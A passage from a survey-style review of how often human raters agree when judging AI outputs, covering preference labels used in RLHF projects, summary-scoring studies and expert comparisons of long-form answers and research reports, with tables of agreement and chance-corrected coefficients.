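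Chance probably doesn't explain the gap. The paper describes its error bars as 95 percent intervals, which would make the gap more than four standard errors. If these particular margins are standard errors instead, the gap is still more than two. The margins could be too narrow, though, if they were calculated as if all the comparisons from one ranking were independent, because a labeler who misreads a prompt can get many of its 36 pairs wrong.

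The screened and unscreened labelers may have judged different material. The screened labelers produced the training data, in which most of the answers came from the supervised models, so many comparisons were between similar answers. The unscreened labelers produced no training data and helped with the final evaluation, where some of the differences between models were large, which makes agreement easier. For example, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 85 percent of the time. The instructions also changed from putting helpfulness to the user first during training to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers revised the training instructions as they went along, so two screened labelers might not always have worked from the same version.

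Different material seems the most likely reason for the gap between screened and unscreened labelers. Among the summarization researchers, agreement varied by 15 points with the type of pair alone, three times the gap here. Screening could also have lowered agreement, since the team wanted people who would between them notice offense to many different groups. There is little sign that the unscreened labelers relied on a simple cue, as the 2019 labelers did with copied sentences, because the screened and unscreened labelers ranked the models in a similar order.

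A separate experiment suggests that the screened labelers' personal tastes had little effect on the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues divided these labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups with 72.4 percent accuracy and those of labelers in the remaining group with 69.6 percent accuracy. The drop should have been larger if each labeler had strong and unusual preferences.

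### Crowd workers chosen for their writing

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had crowd workers chat with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. For about two-thirds of the data, the workers picked the more helpful and honest response. For the rest, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Instead of selecting workers for agreement, they reviewed the roughly 20 most active workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, on the theory that people who write well also judge well.

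When the researchers later labeled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowd workers about 63 percent of the time. The dataset excluded comparisons in which the worker had expressed the weakest possible preference, so it already lacked many of the closest calls. The standard error for 320 comparisons is just under 3 percentage points, so the rate is well below the 73 percent agreement between labelers and researchers in the summarization project.

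Some of the gap may have causes other than poor judgment by the workers. Bai and colleagues suspected that their sample was unrepresentative, because their preference model (their name for a reward model) was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The workers had also written their side of the conversation and knew what they wanted from it, while a researcher reading it later had to guess. Where the two disagreed about which response was more helpful, the worker could easily have been right. Labelers in the summarization projects had no such advantage, because neither they nor the researchers knew the person who had written the post.

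The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did, even though it was trained on the workers' choices. This can happen if many of the workers' errors were random, because random errors tend to cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons. Errors the workers shared would remain, and the researchers noticed, for instance, that workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

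The preference model could also be misled by answers that only looked good. In each of its three most confident mistakes on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. In the worst one, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the better response, the assistant says it doesn't know. The model strongly preferred a fluent response stating that the Electoral College has 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of them. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) The model may have failed partly because people wrote both responses and it had been trained only on machine-written ones.

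### Students checking AI labels

Some developers now have AI models write the preference labels and use people only to check them. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, built a Chinese dataset this way, with GPT-4 choosing the better answer. To check the labels, three PhD students judged 300 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. All three were native Chinese speakers with research interests in computer science. Agreement between two students was 76.7, 78.7 or 80.0 percent, depending on which two were compared.

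Those percentages are exactly 230, 236 and 240 pairs out of 300, so Jin and colleagues evidently kept pairs with ties. They probably counted it as disagreement when one student marked a tie and another chose one of the pair. If so, the students' agreement would have been even higher with ties removed.

The pairs were probably easier to judge than those in the earlier projects. The answers came from 65 models with between 0.5 billion and 236 billion parameters. The researchers sorted the answers to each prompt into five clusters by similarity and took one answer from each, making sure to include GPT-4's. As a result, the answers in a pair differ a lot, often in quality too. OpenAI's teams collected many of their labels on pairs of answers from a single model, where the differences are smaller.

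The six AI judges the team tested, including GPT-4, agreed with each other about 93 percent of the time on average, and with the students about 83 percent. The labelers in 2019 also agreed more with each other than with the researchers, but the AI judges' results aren't evidence of the same problem. If the AI judges simply made fewer random errors than the students, the two groups should have agreed about 85 percent of the time. The 2-point difference could easily come from students calling ties where the AI judges picked a winner.

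### The rates on one scale

The table converts the rates to chance-corrected agreement, taking chance as 25 percent for four options and 50 percent for two. For WebGPT, the lower value assumes that each rater called one pair in five equal, and the higher value assumes no ties. The TaP values also assume no ties, and would be higher if the students used the tie option and only exact matches counted as agreement.

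Three OpenAI projects reported labeler agreement of about 73 percent, on short summaries, long answers and customer requests. This similarity does not establish a fixed rate of human agreement, because the WebGPT figure would be higher under the summarization project's tie rule, and InstructGPT's screened labelers had passed a test of agreement with the researchers before they started.

| Project and task | Raters | Ties | Agreement | Chance-corrected |
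|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four summaries | Two researchers | Not allowed | 61 ± 5% | 0.48 |
| | Two labelers | Not allowed | 46 ± 2% | 0.28 |
| | Researcher and labeler | Not allowed | 38 ± 5% | 0.17 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, two summaries from the 1.3B supervised model | Two researchers | Dropped | 73 ± 4% | 0.46 |
| | Researcher and labeler | Dropped | 77 ± 2% | 0.54 |
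| | Two labelers | Dropped | 69 ± 2% | 0.37 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, whole training set | Researcher and labeler | Dropped | 73 ± 3% | 0.46 |
| | Two labelers | Dropped | 72% | 0.44 |
| Nakano and colleagues, two long answers with references | Researcher and labeler | Half credit | 74% | 0.46–0.48 |
| | Two labelers | Half credit | 73% | 0.44–0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, answers to customers' prompts | Two screened labelers | Not given with the rate | 72.6 ± 1.5% | 0.45 |
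| | Two unscreened labelers | Not given with the rate | 77.3 ± 1.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues, two chat responses | Researcher and crowd worker | Weakest preferences dropped | About 63% | 0.26 |
| Jin and colleagues, two answers in Chinese | Two PhD students | Allowed and kept | 77–80% | 0.53–0.60 |

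## Studies in which experts and crowd workers scored summaries

Projects that train models often collect one choice per pair of texts, whereas researchers who evaluate summaries tend to collect at least three ratings per summary. Many of these researchers ask about accuracy, coverage and overall quality separately. In their studies, chance-corrected agreement ranges from about zero to above 0.9, although the highest values come from a coefficient that gives nearly full credit when ratings differ only slightly. Agreement also depends heavily on what raters are asked, since a single pool of crowd workers produced values from 0.22 to 0.75 on different tasks.

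### Scores for four qualities

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected scores for summaries of 100 news articles by 16 models. Five crowd workers and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- coherence, whether the sentences build into an organized whole
- consistency, whether the article supports every statement
- fluency, whether the individual sentences are well written
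- relevance, whether the summary contains the important content and nothing else

All three experts had written about summarization, two in academic papers and one in a senior thesis, but they did not necessarily know the subjects of the articles.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. In a second round, the three experts rechecked scores that were far apart, with each other's first scores visible. If one expert's score was more than 2 points from another's and the other two were within a point of each other, that expert rechecked it. For any other gap of more than 2 points, all three rechecked their scores. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71.

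The second round shows that the experts could settle many of their widest differences. But their revised scores weren't independent, so 0.41 is the better estimate of agreement between two experts who haven't conferred. Alpha would rise if an expert who had overlooked a false statement corrected the score, but also if an expert gave in to the other two. Fabbri and colleagues saw this risk and encouraged the experts to stay critical. To separate correction from conformity, the experts could have rescored the summaries without seeing anyone else's scores. Alpha is also very sensitive to wide gaps because it squares the differences between numeric scores, so one 3-point gap counts as much as nine 1-point gaps.

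The crowd workers agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did in their first round, but the two groups' average scores had almost no correlation. Random carelessness can't easily explain this. If a single rater's scores have reliability r, the average of n raters has reliability nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), which gives 0.83 for five crowd workers and 0.68 for three experts in the first round. If both groups had judged the same thing, their averages should have correlated at about 0.75 (the square root of 0.83 × 0.68). The crowd workers probably shared a standard of their own, as the labelers hired by Ziegler and colleagues did.

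The crowd workers also seem to have scored each summary's overall quality four times instead of judging the four qualities separately. One summary, about a palace guard who slipped, said the incident was "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. Another summary said the incident was caught on a manhole cover. The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency, and the crowd workers gave it 3.4. *Beyond N-Grams*, a 2025 paper on summaries in several languages, reports agreement of about zero in earlier experiments with the same four qualities. The researchers then kept only coherence and consistency.

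### Choosing the best news summary

By 2022, GPT-3 could summarize news articles when prompted, apparently without training on the standard news summary datasets used to train earlier models. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3 with two other models, BRIO and T0, on 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles. Three crowd workers read the summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. The researchers deliberately didn't define a good summary, and asked the workers to choose based on what they would want to see when browsing the web.

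GPT-3 won the majority vote on 58 percent of the CNN articles and 57 percent of the BBC ones, well ahead of either rival, but raters often disagreed about individual articles. The three raters unanimously chose GPT-3 on fewer than 30 percent of articles. On more than 60 percent, at least one rater gave a "best" vote to the runner-up, which was BRIO for CNN and T0 for the BBC.

Agreement was lower still when the summaries were closer in quality. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, paid freelance writers to summarize news articles in about 50 words and had a version of GPT-3 write summaries of the same length. Six raters then compared the same 100 pairs. On average, they liked the writers' and the model's summaries equally. Alpha was 0.07 for overall preference and 0.32 for which summary contained more facts. If we ignore ties,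 those values correspond to about 54 and 66 percent agreement. The difference is partly because the researchers had rejected candidate raters who disagreed with them about the number of facts, but hadn't screened anyone on overall preference.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that each rater had a stable preference for either the writers' summaries or the model's. The one example they give is weak evidence for this. A rater who had also written summaries for the project, mostly in their own words, chose the model's more heavily copied summaries 57 percent of the time.

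With 100 pairs the standard error is 5 points, so that result is consistent with no preference. The researchers don't report having anyone judge the same pair twice. Mild preferences for or against the model would explain little of the disagreement. If one rater chose the model 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, and they otherwise chose at random, they would agree 48 percent of the time instead of 50. Unless their overall preferences were much stronger, the raters mostly disagreed about particular pairs.

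### Scores given without reading the article

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence of personal taste. Crowd workers scored summaries by 12 models from 1 to 5 in three tasks. In the first, they did not see the article and scored how good the summary seemed. In the second, they read the article and scored how well the summary captured its key points. In the third, they scored how similar the summary's content was to that of a reference summary written by a person. Alpha was 0.35 for the first task, 0.22 for the second and 0.27 for the third.

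Workers therefore agreed least when they had read the article and had to decide for themselves what mattered in it. Reading it also made little difference to the models' average scores. The averages with and without the article had a correlation of 0.93, and those with the article had a correlation of 0.88 with summary length. Liu and colleagues also examined the scores of four workers who had each scored about 20 examples. A worker's score for a summary with the article had a correlation of 0.40 with the same worker's score without it, but only 0.19 with the average of the other workers' scores. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that workers' own tastes influenced their scores, as did a shared preference for longer summaries.

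### Checking one fact at a time

Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the overall score with a list of small factual checks, using a three-step procedure. One example uses this sentence from a reference summary of a football report: "Arsenal goalkeeper clattered Oscar inside the box."

1. A researcher splits the sentence into facts that each stand alone, using the rest of the summary to fill in names. This one gives four: David Ospina clattered Oscar, Ospina plays for Arsenal, Ospina is a goalkeeper, and the clash occurred inside the box.
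2. Three crowd workers read a model's summary and mark each fact as present or absent.
3. The summary's score is the share of facts present. BRIO's summary contained the first three facts but didn't mention the box, so it gets 3 out of 4 for this sentence.

Alpha for these checks was 0.75. The workers came from the same pool whose ratings on the 1-to-5 scales had alphas of 0.22 to 0.35, so better workers can't explain the increase. On the main dataset, models' summaries contained roughly 40 percent of the facts. At that rate, an alpha of 0.75 means that two workers gave the same answer about 88 percent of the time.

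Even such small checks require some judgment. GPT-3's summary of the same match mentioned Arsenal and "the opposing goalkeeper" but never named Ospina. It got credit for the fact that Ospina plays for Arsenal, but not for the fact that he is a goalkeeper.

The larger problem is that the reference summary determines which facts count as important. Both models' summaries included the possibility that Oscar had a concussion, but neither got credit because the reference left it out. BRIO's summary contained seven of the reference's nine facts, and GPT-3's contained three. Yet workers who scored the two summaries against the article preferred GPT-3's, by 4.00 to 3.33. Across the 12 models, the fact-based scores (adjusted for length) had almost no correlation with the scores for capturing the article's key points. High agreement on the checks is therefore not evidence that people agree about which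 summary covers the article better.

Writing the list also takes judgment. *QAPyramid* (2024), which proposes a question-and-answer alternative, argues that people split the same summary into different facts of different sizes. In a trial, Liu and colleagues had several people write lists for the same references, and agreement on the matching step barely changed. That result doesn't show that a summary would get the same score from two different lists.

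In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) split summaries of about 200 words into clauses, and three freelancers marked whether the source supported each one. This method measures faithfulness and needs no reference summary. Their instructions give the example "Lemuel knocks down Retief", a clause from a summary of a science fiction story. In the story, Retief punches Lemuel, who ends up out cold, so the right answer is "no".

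The researchers compared the clause method with a single score for the whole summary, using 120 summaries of stories and biomedical articles. With the clause method, the standard deviation between raters on a 100-point scale fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for biomedical articles. When the researchers stopped the biomedical models from copying long phrases, it fell less, from 11.7 to 9.3. Different people did the two tasks, and only those who checked clauses are reported to have passed a test of finding errors, which may account for some of the drop.

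Averaging over clauses also helps explain why the method gives steadier scores even though the three raters split on nearly one clause in five. All three agreed on 82 percent of story clauses, so pairs of raters agreed on 88 percent on average. A summary of that length has perhaps 20 to 25 clauses. If disagreements on different clauses were independent, they would mostly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the final scores would be about 5 points. The method also gives every clause equal weight, so getting a minor detail wrong lowers the score as much as getting the winner of the fight wrong.

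A side experiment by Krishna and colleagues allows a rare check on whether agreement reflects accuracy. They altered 50 clauses by swapping names or adding negations and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones, so the right answers were known. The raters had a kappa of 0.71, from which the independent-error model predicts 92 percent accuracy, and their actual accuracy was 93 percent. Crowd workers on a similar test had a kappa of 0.15, from which the model predicts 69 percent accuracy, and their actual accuracy was 62 percent. Planted errors have clear answers, though, and the model's predictions may be less accurate for the subtler mistakes that AI systems make.

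### Expert ratings of recent summaries

Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so many expert ratings are now near the top of the scale. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists gave summaries by Anthropic's Sonnet model an average of 9.12 out of 10 for correctness and gave summaries by a clinical expert 9.14.

In *SciZoom* (2026), two raters with a background in machine learning or language processing checked 223 AI-written statements of what scientific papers had contributed. Kappa was only 0.50, but lopsided ratings probably lowered it, since 91.7 percent of the statements were rated fully supported. If the two raters gave that rating about equally often, they agreed on about 92 percent of the statements. Neither rater found any statement unsupported, so every disagreement was over whether a statement was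 fully or only partly supported, usually because of an imprecise number.

In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two raters scored AI-written descriptions of the legal issues in court judgments from 1 to 5. They gave identical scores for 64 to 100 percent of the 28 issues they both rated, depending on the quality being scored. The share was lowest for whether the issue was stated at the right level of generality. The paper's main agreement coefficient, Gwet's AC2, was at least 0.93 for every quality, but it could hardly have been low. The version used gives 94 percent credit for scores one point apart, and at least 89 percent of the scores on every quality were within one point of each other. The share of identical scores is probably the most informative figure here.

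Agreement is lower when legal summaries call for interpretation. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) tested whether AI summaries of court cases favor one side when the model is told to write for, say, a defense attorney. Raters' kappa on which party a summary favored was 0.47 in criminal cases and 0.28 in private-law cases. The intraclass correlations for how fully the summaries included the facts and the court's reasoning were 0.61 and 0.57. These correlations are for the average of several raters' scores and would be lower for a single rater. Both 95 percent intervals run from below zero to about 0.9, so the correlations give almost no information about how well the raters agreed.

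### Faithfulness, coverage and overall quality

The table sets out the coefficients by what raters had to judge.

| Judgment | Study and raters | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference between two summaries | Zhang and colleagues, freelancers | 0.07 |
| Which summary has more facts | Zhang and colleagues, same freelancers | 0.32 |
| Coverage of the article's key points, 1–5 | Liu and colleagues, crowd workers | 0.22 |
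| Whether listed facts are present | Liu and colleagues, same pool | 0.75 |
| Whether the source supports each clause | Krishna and colleagues, freelancers | 0.74 (stories), 0.53 (biomedical) |
| Whether the paper supports each statement | *SciZoom*, two specialists | 0.50 |
| Four qualities, 1–5 | Fabbri and colleagues, crowd workers | 0.49 |
| | Fabbri and colleagues, experts before conferring | 0.41 |

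Overall preference has the lowest agreement in the table, with a coefficient of 0.07. The pairs being compared were close in quality, which lowers any coefficient, but the same raters agreed more about the number of facts in those pairs. Agreement is next lowest for coverage when raters have to decide for themselves what is important. When raters are given a list of facts to look for, they agree about coverage as well as they do about faithfulness.

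The experts in *SummEval* also differed more over relevance and coherence than over consistency and fluency, even after conferring. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most models averaged above 4.6 out of 5 for consistency, and raters who nearly always give a 5 can't differ much.

Overall preference could be the hardest to agree on because raters must weigh the qualities against each other. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Crowd workers scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT's and Claude's on coherence. Two people could accept those scores and still prefer different summaries if one cares more about missing information and the other about how well the text reads.

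## Domain experts comparing long-form answers

Long-form answers often have no source to check them against, so several teams have hired domain experts to compare them. In most of these studies, two experts choose the same answer 55 to 80 percent of the time, which is similar to the rate for OpenAI's trained labelers, so expertise hasn't clearly raised agreement. Much of the variation comes from how the studies handle ties and which systems they compare.

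### Experts in seven fields

*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* was the first study to focus on how people judge long-form answers. Xu, Song and colleagues hired 13 experts through Upwork, each with at least a bachelor's degree and work experience in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing or history. The questions came from two Reddit forums, one for simple explanations and one for history. The experts compared 140 pairs of answers, of which 75 had a popular answer by a Reddit user and one by GPT-3, and 65 had a popular answer and a less popular one. For each pair, they picked the better answer, marked whether the decision was difficult and justified it in a paragraph. The whole task took 15 to 30 minutes per question.

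The experts made 260 judgments in all. Chemistry, law and computing had only one expert each, so agreement between experts can be measured on only 80 pairs, 20 in each of the other four fields.

| Field | Experts | Pairs with a unanimous verdict | Agreement between two experts | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 2 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0.40 |
| Physics | 2 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0.50 |
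| Biology | 3 | 13 of 20 | 77% | 0.52 |
| History | 3 | 15 of 20 | 83% | 0.65 |

The paper reports the kappas. The counts come from a side experiment that used only unanimous pairs, and the agreement rates are calculated from those counts. The rate across all four fields is 78 percent, close to Xu and colleagues' estimate of 80 percent.

The order of the fields means little with so few pairs. If the two economists had agreed on one more pair, their kappa would have matched the physicists' 0.50. The gap between economics and history is 13 points, with a standard error of about 12.

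Xu and colleagues also report that experts agreed more when people had written both answers than when GPT-3 had written one. They give no separate figures, and in economics the opposite must be true. Of the 20 votes on pairs with a GPT-3 answer, 18 went to GPT-3, so the two economists disagreed on at most two of those ten pairs. They disagreed on six pairs in total, so they must have disagreed on at least four of the ten pairs of human answers.

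Some of the agreement may come from a shared preference for longer answers. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the experts' choices 68 percent of the time. On WebGPT's comparisons between two AI answers, the same rule matched the labelers' choices only 57 percent of the time. Longer answers can be more complete, so the experts' preference may be reasonable.

### The experts' reasons

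Xu and colleagues read 50 justifications by the experts and 50 by WebGPT's labelers, and noted which qualities each mentioned and which seemed to decide the choice. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and labelers 20 times. One expert rejected an explanation of blood clots because it implied that blood thinners break clots down. Completeness seemed to decide 12 of the experts' choices and 6 of the labelers'. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups, at the same rate, but labelers were much more likely than experts to decide on conciseness or specific detail.

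The difference in accuracy is too large to be chance, but the experts' knowledge may not fully explain it. They were asked on their form to quote any incorrect statement and explain the error, whereas WebGPT's labelers didn't have to find out whether claims were true. The experts also wrote almost four times as much, which left more room to mention everything, and the two groups judged answers to different questions. The difference in completeness, 12 against 6, could easily be chance.

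### Different priorities or mistakes

Xu and colleagues argue that experts disagree because they value accuracy, completeness and clarity differently, not because either has failed to evaluate the answers properly. Their best example is a question about how a speaker can produce many frequencies at once. One answer compares sound to ocean waves that collide and merge into a new pattern. One physics expert chose it because the picture made the idea easy to grasp. The other rejected it because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal, meaning the air moves back and forth along the wave's direction of travel.

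That is partly a difference in priorities. But transverse and longitudinal waves add together in the same way, so the objection doesn't affect what the analogy was meant to explain. The expert who raised it may have given too much weight to a correct but irrelevant fact.

Experts can also miss the same mistake. Another question is about how a sperm cell comes to carry an X or a Y chromosome. The longer answer, as the paper prints it, gives both males and females an XY pair, although females have two X chromosomes. The shorter answer has a smaller mistake, about which cell division separates the X from the Y. Two biology experts preferred the longer answer, and one complained that the shorter one didn't distinguish between men and women. The printed parts of their comments don't mention the XY error.

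These examples can't show how common mistakes are. If every pair had a right answer and each expert independently missed it one time in eight, they would agree 78 percent of the time, which matches the observed rate. The researchers could have distinguished mistakes from differing priorities by giving the experts some pairs twice. An expert who cares most about accuracy should choose the same answer again, while one who misread an answer or guessed often won't. It would also help to know whether the experts disagreed mostly on decisions they had marked as difficult.

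### Research reports on computer science

Hwang and colleagues ran a larger study with much longer texts. They took 200 computer science questions from real users and collected reports from six systems, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Elicit and Perplexity. For each question, two experts read the same three reports, and each expert awarded gold, silver and bronze medals according to personal preference, with ties allowed. Each ranking gives three pairwise comparisons, so the 200 questions yielded 600 pairs of reports, each judged by two experts.

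The experts agreed on 55.0 percent of the pairs. This rate looks worse than it is because it counted as disagreement when one expert chose an answer and the other called a tie. Based on the published figures, each expert appears to have called about one pair in six a tie. At that rate, guessing would produce 37 percent agreement, so the chance-corrected figure is about 0.28. That is still well below the 0.46 for the researchers in the summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues.

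Several of the six systems were close in quality, which probably lowered agreement. When Hwang and colleagues kept only the three best systems, the agreement rate was 57.0 percent. It was 64.1 percent with one strong, one middling and one weak system, and 73.1 percent with only the best and worst systems.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Six systems make 15 possible pairings, so if the researchers sampled them evenly, each pairing had only about 40 comparisons. The 18-point gap between the pairing of the best and worst systems and the pairing of the two best has a standard error of about 10 points. But the labels from Stiennon and colleagues follow the same pattern, so the effect is probably real.

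### Depth of expertise

Hwang and colleagues had assigned those questions at random, so an expert in one branch of computer science could be judging reports about another. They also ran two smaller experiments that matched questions to experts more closely. In the near-expert setting, four experts sorted unused questions by how close they were to their own field, and each judged the reports for five of them. In the deep-expert setting, all five experts each wrote five questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and judged the resulting reports. In both settings, they also rated each report's relevance, coverage and citations before ranking the three reports.

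Only one expert judged each question in these settings, so the results can't show whether experts with deeper knowledge agree more with each other. They show how often an expert's preference matched an AI model's scores for the same qualities.

| Who is compared | Random questions | Near-expert | Deep-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and another expert | 55.0% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Expert and automated score | 51.6% | 65.0% | 57.3% |

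Expert disagreement explains only part of the mismatch with the automated score. On random questions where both experts gave the same verdict, the score matched that verdict only 62.4 percent of the time.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI model judges more like a near-expert than a deep expert, but the evidence from preferences is weak. The difference in agreement is about 8 points, and its standard error is at least as large because there were only 60 near-expert comparisons and 75 deep-expert ones. The two settings also used different questions, and the researchers replaced Elicit in the deep-expert setting because they had lost access to it. That replacement should have raised agreement, because experts consistently ranked Elicit's reports lower than the automated score did. On relevance, however, the model's ratings agreed more with those of deep experts (54.7 percent) than with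 those of near-experts (43.3 percent).

A follow-up gives better evidence that depth of expertise matters. The experts reviewed 151 passages whose relevance they and the model had judged differently, and they could often see the model's reasoning. They could keep their own verdict, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective. Near-experts switched more often than deep experts, who more often called the difference subjective. In both settings, the experts kept their original verdict only 15 to 17 percent of the time.

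That figure is surprisingly low for experts, especially on questions they had written themselves. It suggests that many judgments of relevance were close calls, which would also lead two experts to disagree with each other. However, the experts saw an argument only for the model's side, and some may have switched because it was persuasive rather than right.

Hwang and colleagues also used the separate ratings to see what each expert cared about. One expert's rankings mostly followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's followed relevance and how fully the citations supported the claims. The researchers infer that experts differ in their idea of a good answer, not only in how they weight each quality, and that much of the disagreement comes from these personal standards.

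This is plausible, but each expert judged only five or ten questions in these settings, and no two judged the same ones. If one expert happened to get several reports with terrible citations, that expert would seem to care a lot about citations. To measure the weights properly, all five would have to rate and rank the same reports.

### Why the published rates differ

Other teams that evaluate research systems report higher agreement between experts, from 68 percent to a kappa of 0.87. These differences are weak evidence about the experts themselves, because the teams asked for different judgments and counted them differently.

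*OpenScholar* (2024) reports 68 percent agreement among experts. Sixteen experts compared pairs of answers to questions about the scientific literature, with one answer written by an expert and the other by one of three AI systems. They called a tie about 11 percent of the time. Merging the ties raised agreement only to 70 percent, so either the experts tended to call the same pairs ties or few of the pairs with a second rating were called ties.

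Many of these pairs differed obviously in length, since answers from two of the three systems were at least twice as long as the human ones. When experts explained their choices, they mentioned coverage more than any other quality. They spent only about five minutes on each comparison, while the experts hired by Hwang and colleagues spent 45 to 50 minutes on three reports. Quick readers may rely more on visible features such as length, which could raise agreement without improving the verdicts.

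*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) inferred experts' preferences from their scores for individual reports rather than from direct comparisons. Three experts scored reports by four commercial systems on each of 50 research tasks in Chinese. Agreement was 68.4 percent, or 616 out of 900, which is consistent with six pairs of reports and three pairs of experts on each task. Two systems did clearly better than the other two on the benchmark's automated scores, so four of the six pairings set a stronger system against a weaker one. This should have made agreement easier than in the study by Hwang and colleagues.

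Even so, the experts' scores were inconsistent on many tasks. On 13 of the 50, the intraclass correlation was negative, meaning the average scores of the four reports differed by less than the experts' disagreements alone would normally produce. Random scoring would give a negative value on about 56 percent of tasks, so the scores were far from random. Some of the inconsistency may come from differences in how strictly the experts scored, because more than 70 took part and none scored more than three tasks. A harsh expert lowers this coefficient even if all three experts on a task rank the reports in the same order.

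*MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), which covers reports that combine text and images, has a similar agreement rate of 69.8 percent. Its researchers chose pairs to avoid trivial comparisons, so easy pairs are a less likely explanation here. They also report that their automated evaluator matched the majority of three experts on 73.5 percent of pairs. They list the two figures together, but the two aren't directly comparable because a majority is easier to predict than a single expert.

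The 84 percent in *ResearchQA* (2025) may not reflect higher agreement. Experts, most of them PhD students, compared answers from two AI systems and could also choose "tie" or "both bad". The paper used the most common verdict as the label and 84 percent as the upper bound on how often an automated judge could match it. The figure is therefore probably the rate at which individual experts matched the group's label, which their own votes may have helped decide. If three experts judged each pair, 84 percent agreement with the group would mean that two experts agreed only 68 percent of the time. Three people choosing between two answers at random would match their own majority 75 percent of the time.

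The questions in *ResearchQA* should also have made agreement easier. An AI model rated how much good answers to each question could vary, and the researchers removed questions with high ratings. Two experts still agreed only 68 percent of the time, so open-ended questions can't be the main reason for disagreement.

*DeepResearchGym* (2025) has the highest agreement by far, a kappa of 0.87, or about 94 percent agreement. Seven raters chose the better of two reports on 210 questions, without ties. All seven were co-authors of the paper, so they probably shared an idea of what a good report looks like. The systems also differed widely, with scores from about 9 to 90 on the benchmark's automated 100-point scale for clarity. Two of the seven systems were built for short answers and served only as a lower bound.

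Those two systems appear in 11 of the 21 possible pairings. Even if the raters agreed on all of those, they would have had to agree on about 86 percent of the rest to reach 94 percent overall, so the two weak systems can't fully explain the high agreement. But the other five also differed a lot, usually in every respect at once. The automated clarity score alone matched the raters' overall preferences with a kappa of 0.89. When the clearer report is also more accurate and better supported, raters don't need to weigh those qualities against each other.

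*DR-Arena* (2026) reports a similar kappa, 0.88, but for a different task. Two experts audited an automated examiner's verdicts in contests between research systems. The contest questions came with rubrics, which would have settled many of the judgments that experts otherwise make themselves. If the experts saw the examiner's verdicts before giving their own, that would have raised agreement further.

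*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 percent agreement between professionals on work products such as spreadsheets and slide decks. Ties received half credit, and agreement was highest for the weakest models.

The table lists the comparisons of answers and reports. Its chance-corrected values are kappas where the paper reports one and are otherwise calculated. The values for *DeepResearch Bench* and *MMDeepResearch-Bench* assume no ties.

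| Study | Texts | Ties | Agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Reports by six systems | Tie against a choice is disagreement | 55% | About 0.28 |
| *OpenScholar* | An expert's answer and an AI answer | Allowed | 68% | About 0.46 |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | Reports by four systems, scored one at a time | Possible if scores are equal | 68% | 0.37 |
| *MMDeepResearch-Bench* | Reports with images, no trivial pairs | Not given | 70% | 0.40 |
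| *ResearchQA* | Answers by two systems | Left out of the labels | 84%, or 68% between two experts | 0.68 or 0.36 |
| Xu and colleagues | Reddit and GPT-3 answers | Not allowed | 70–83% | 0.40–0.65 |
| *DeepResearchGym* | Reports by seven very unequal systems | Not allowed | About 94% | 0.87 |

Apart from *DeepResearchGym*, the agreement rates are closer together than they first seem. The rate from Hwang and colleagues is the lowest, but it would also be near 70 percent if cases where one rater called a tie and the other chose an answer counted as half an agreement.

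### Explanations in conversation

Li, Alshomary and Muresan (2024), in *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?*, used filmed conversations in which experts explain topics such as black holes and blockchain to college students. At 104 points in these conversations, three raters saw the expert's actual next reply and two alternatives by GPT-4. One was a plain continuation. For the other, the researchers had told GPT-4 which moves to make, such as giving an analogy or testing the student's understanding. The raters came from Upwork and were not chosen for their knowledge of the subjects.

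The raters ranked the three responses without ties. Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the number of response pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau was 0.42 for the two raters who agreed most and 0.167 for all three raters. A tau of 0.42 means that two raters ordered 71 percent of the pairs the same way, and a tau of 0.167 means 58 percent.

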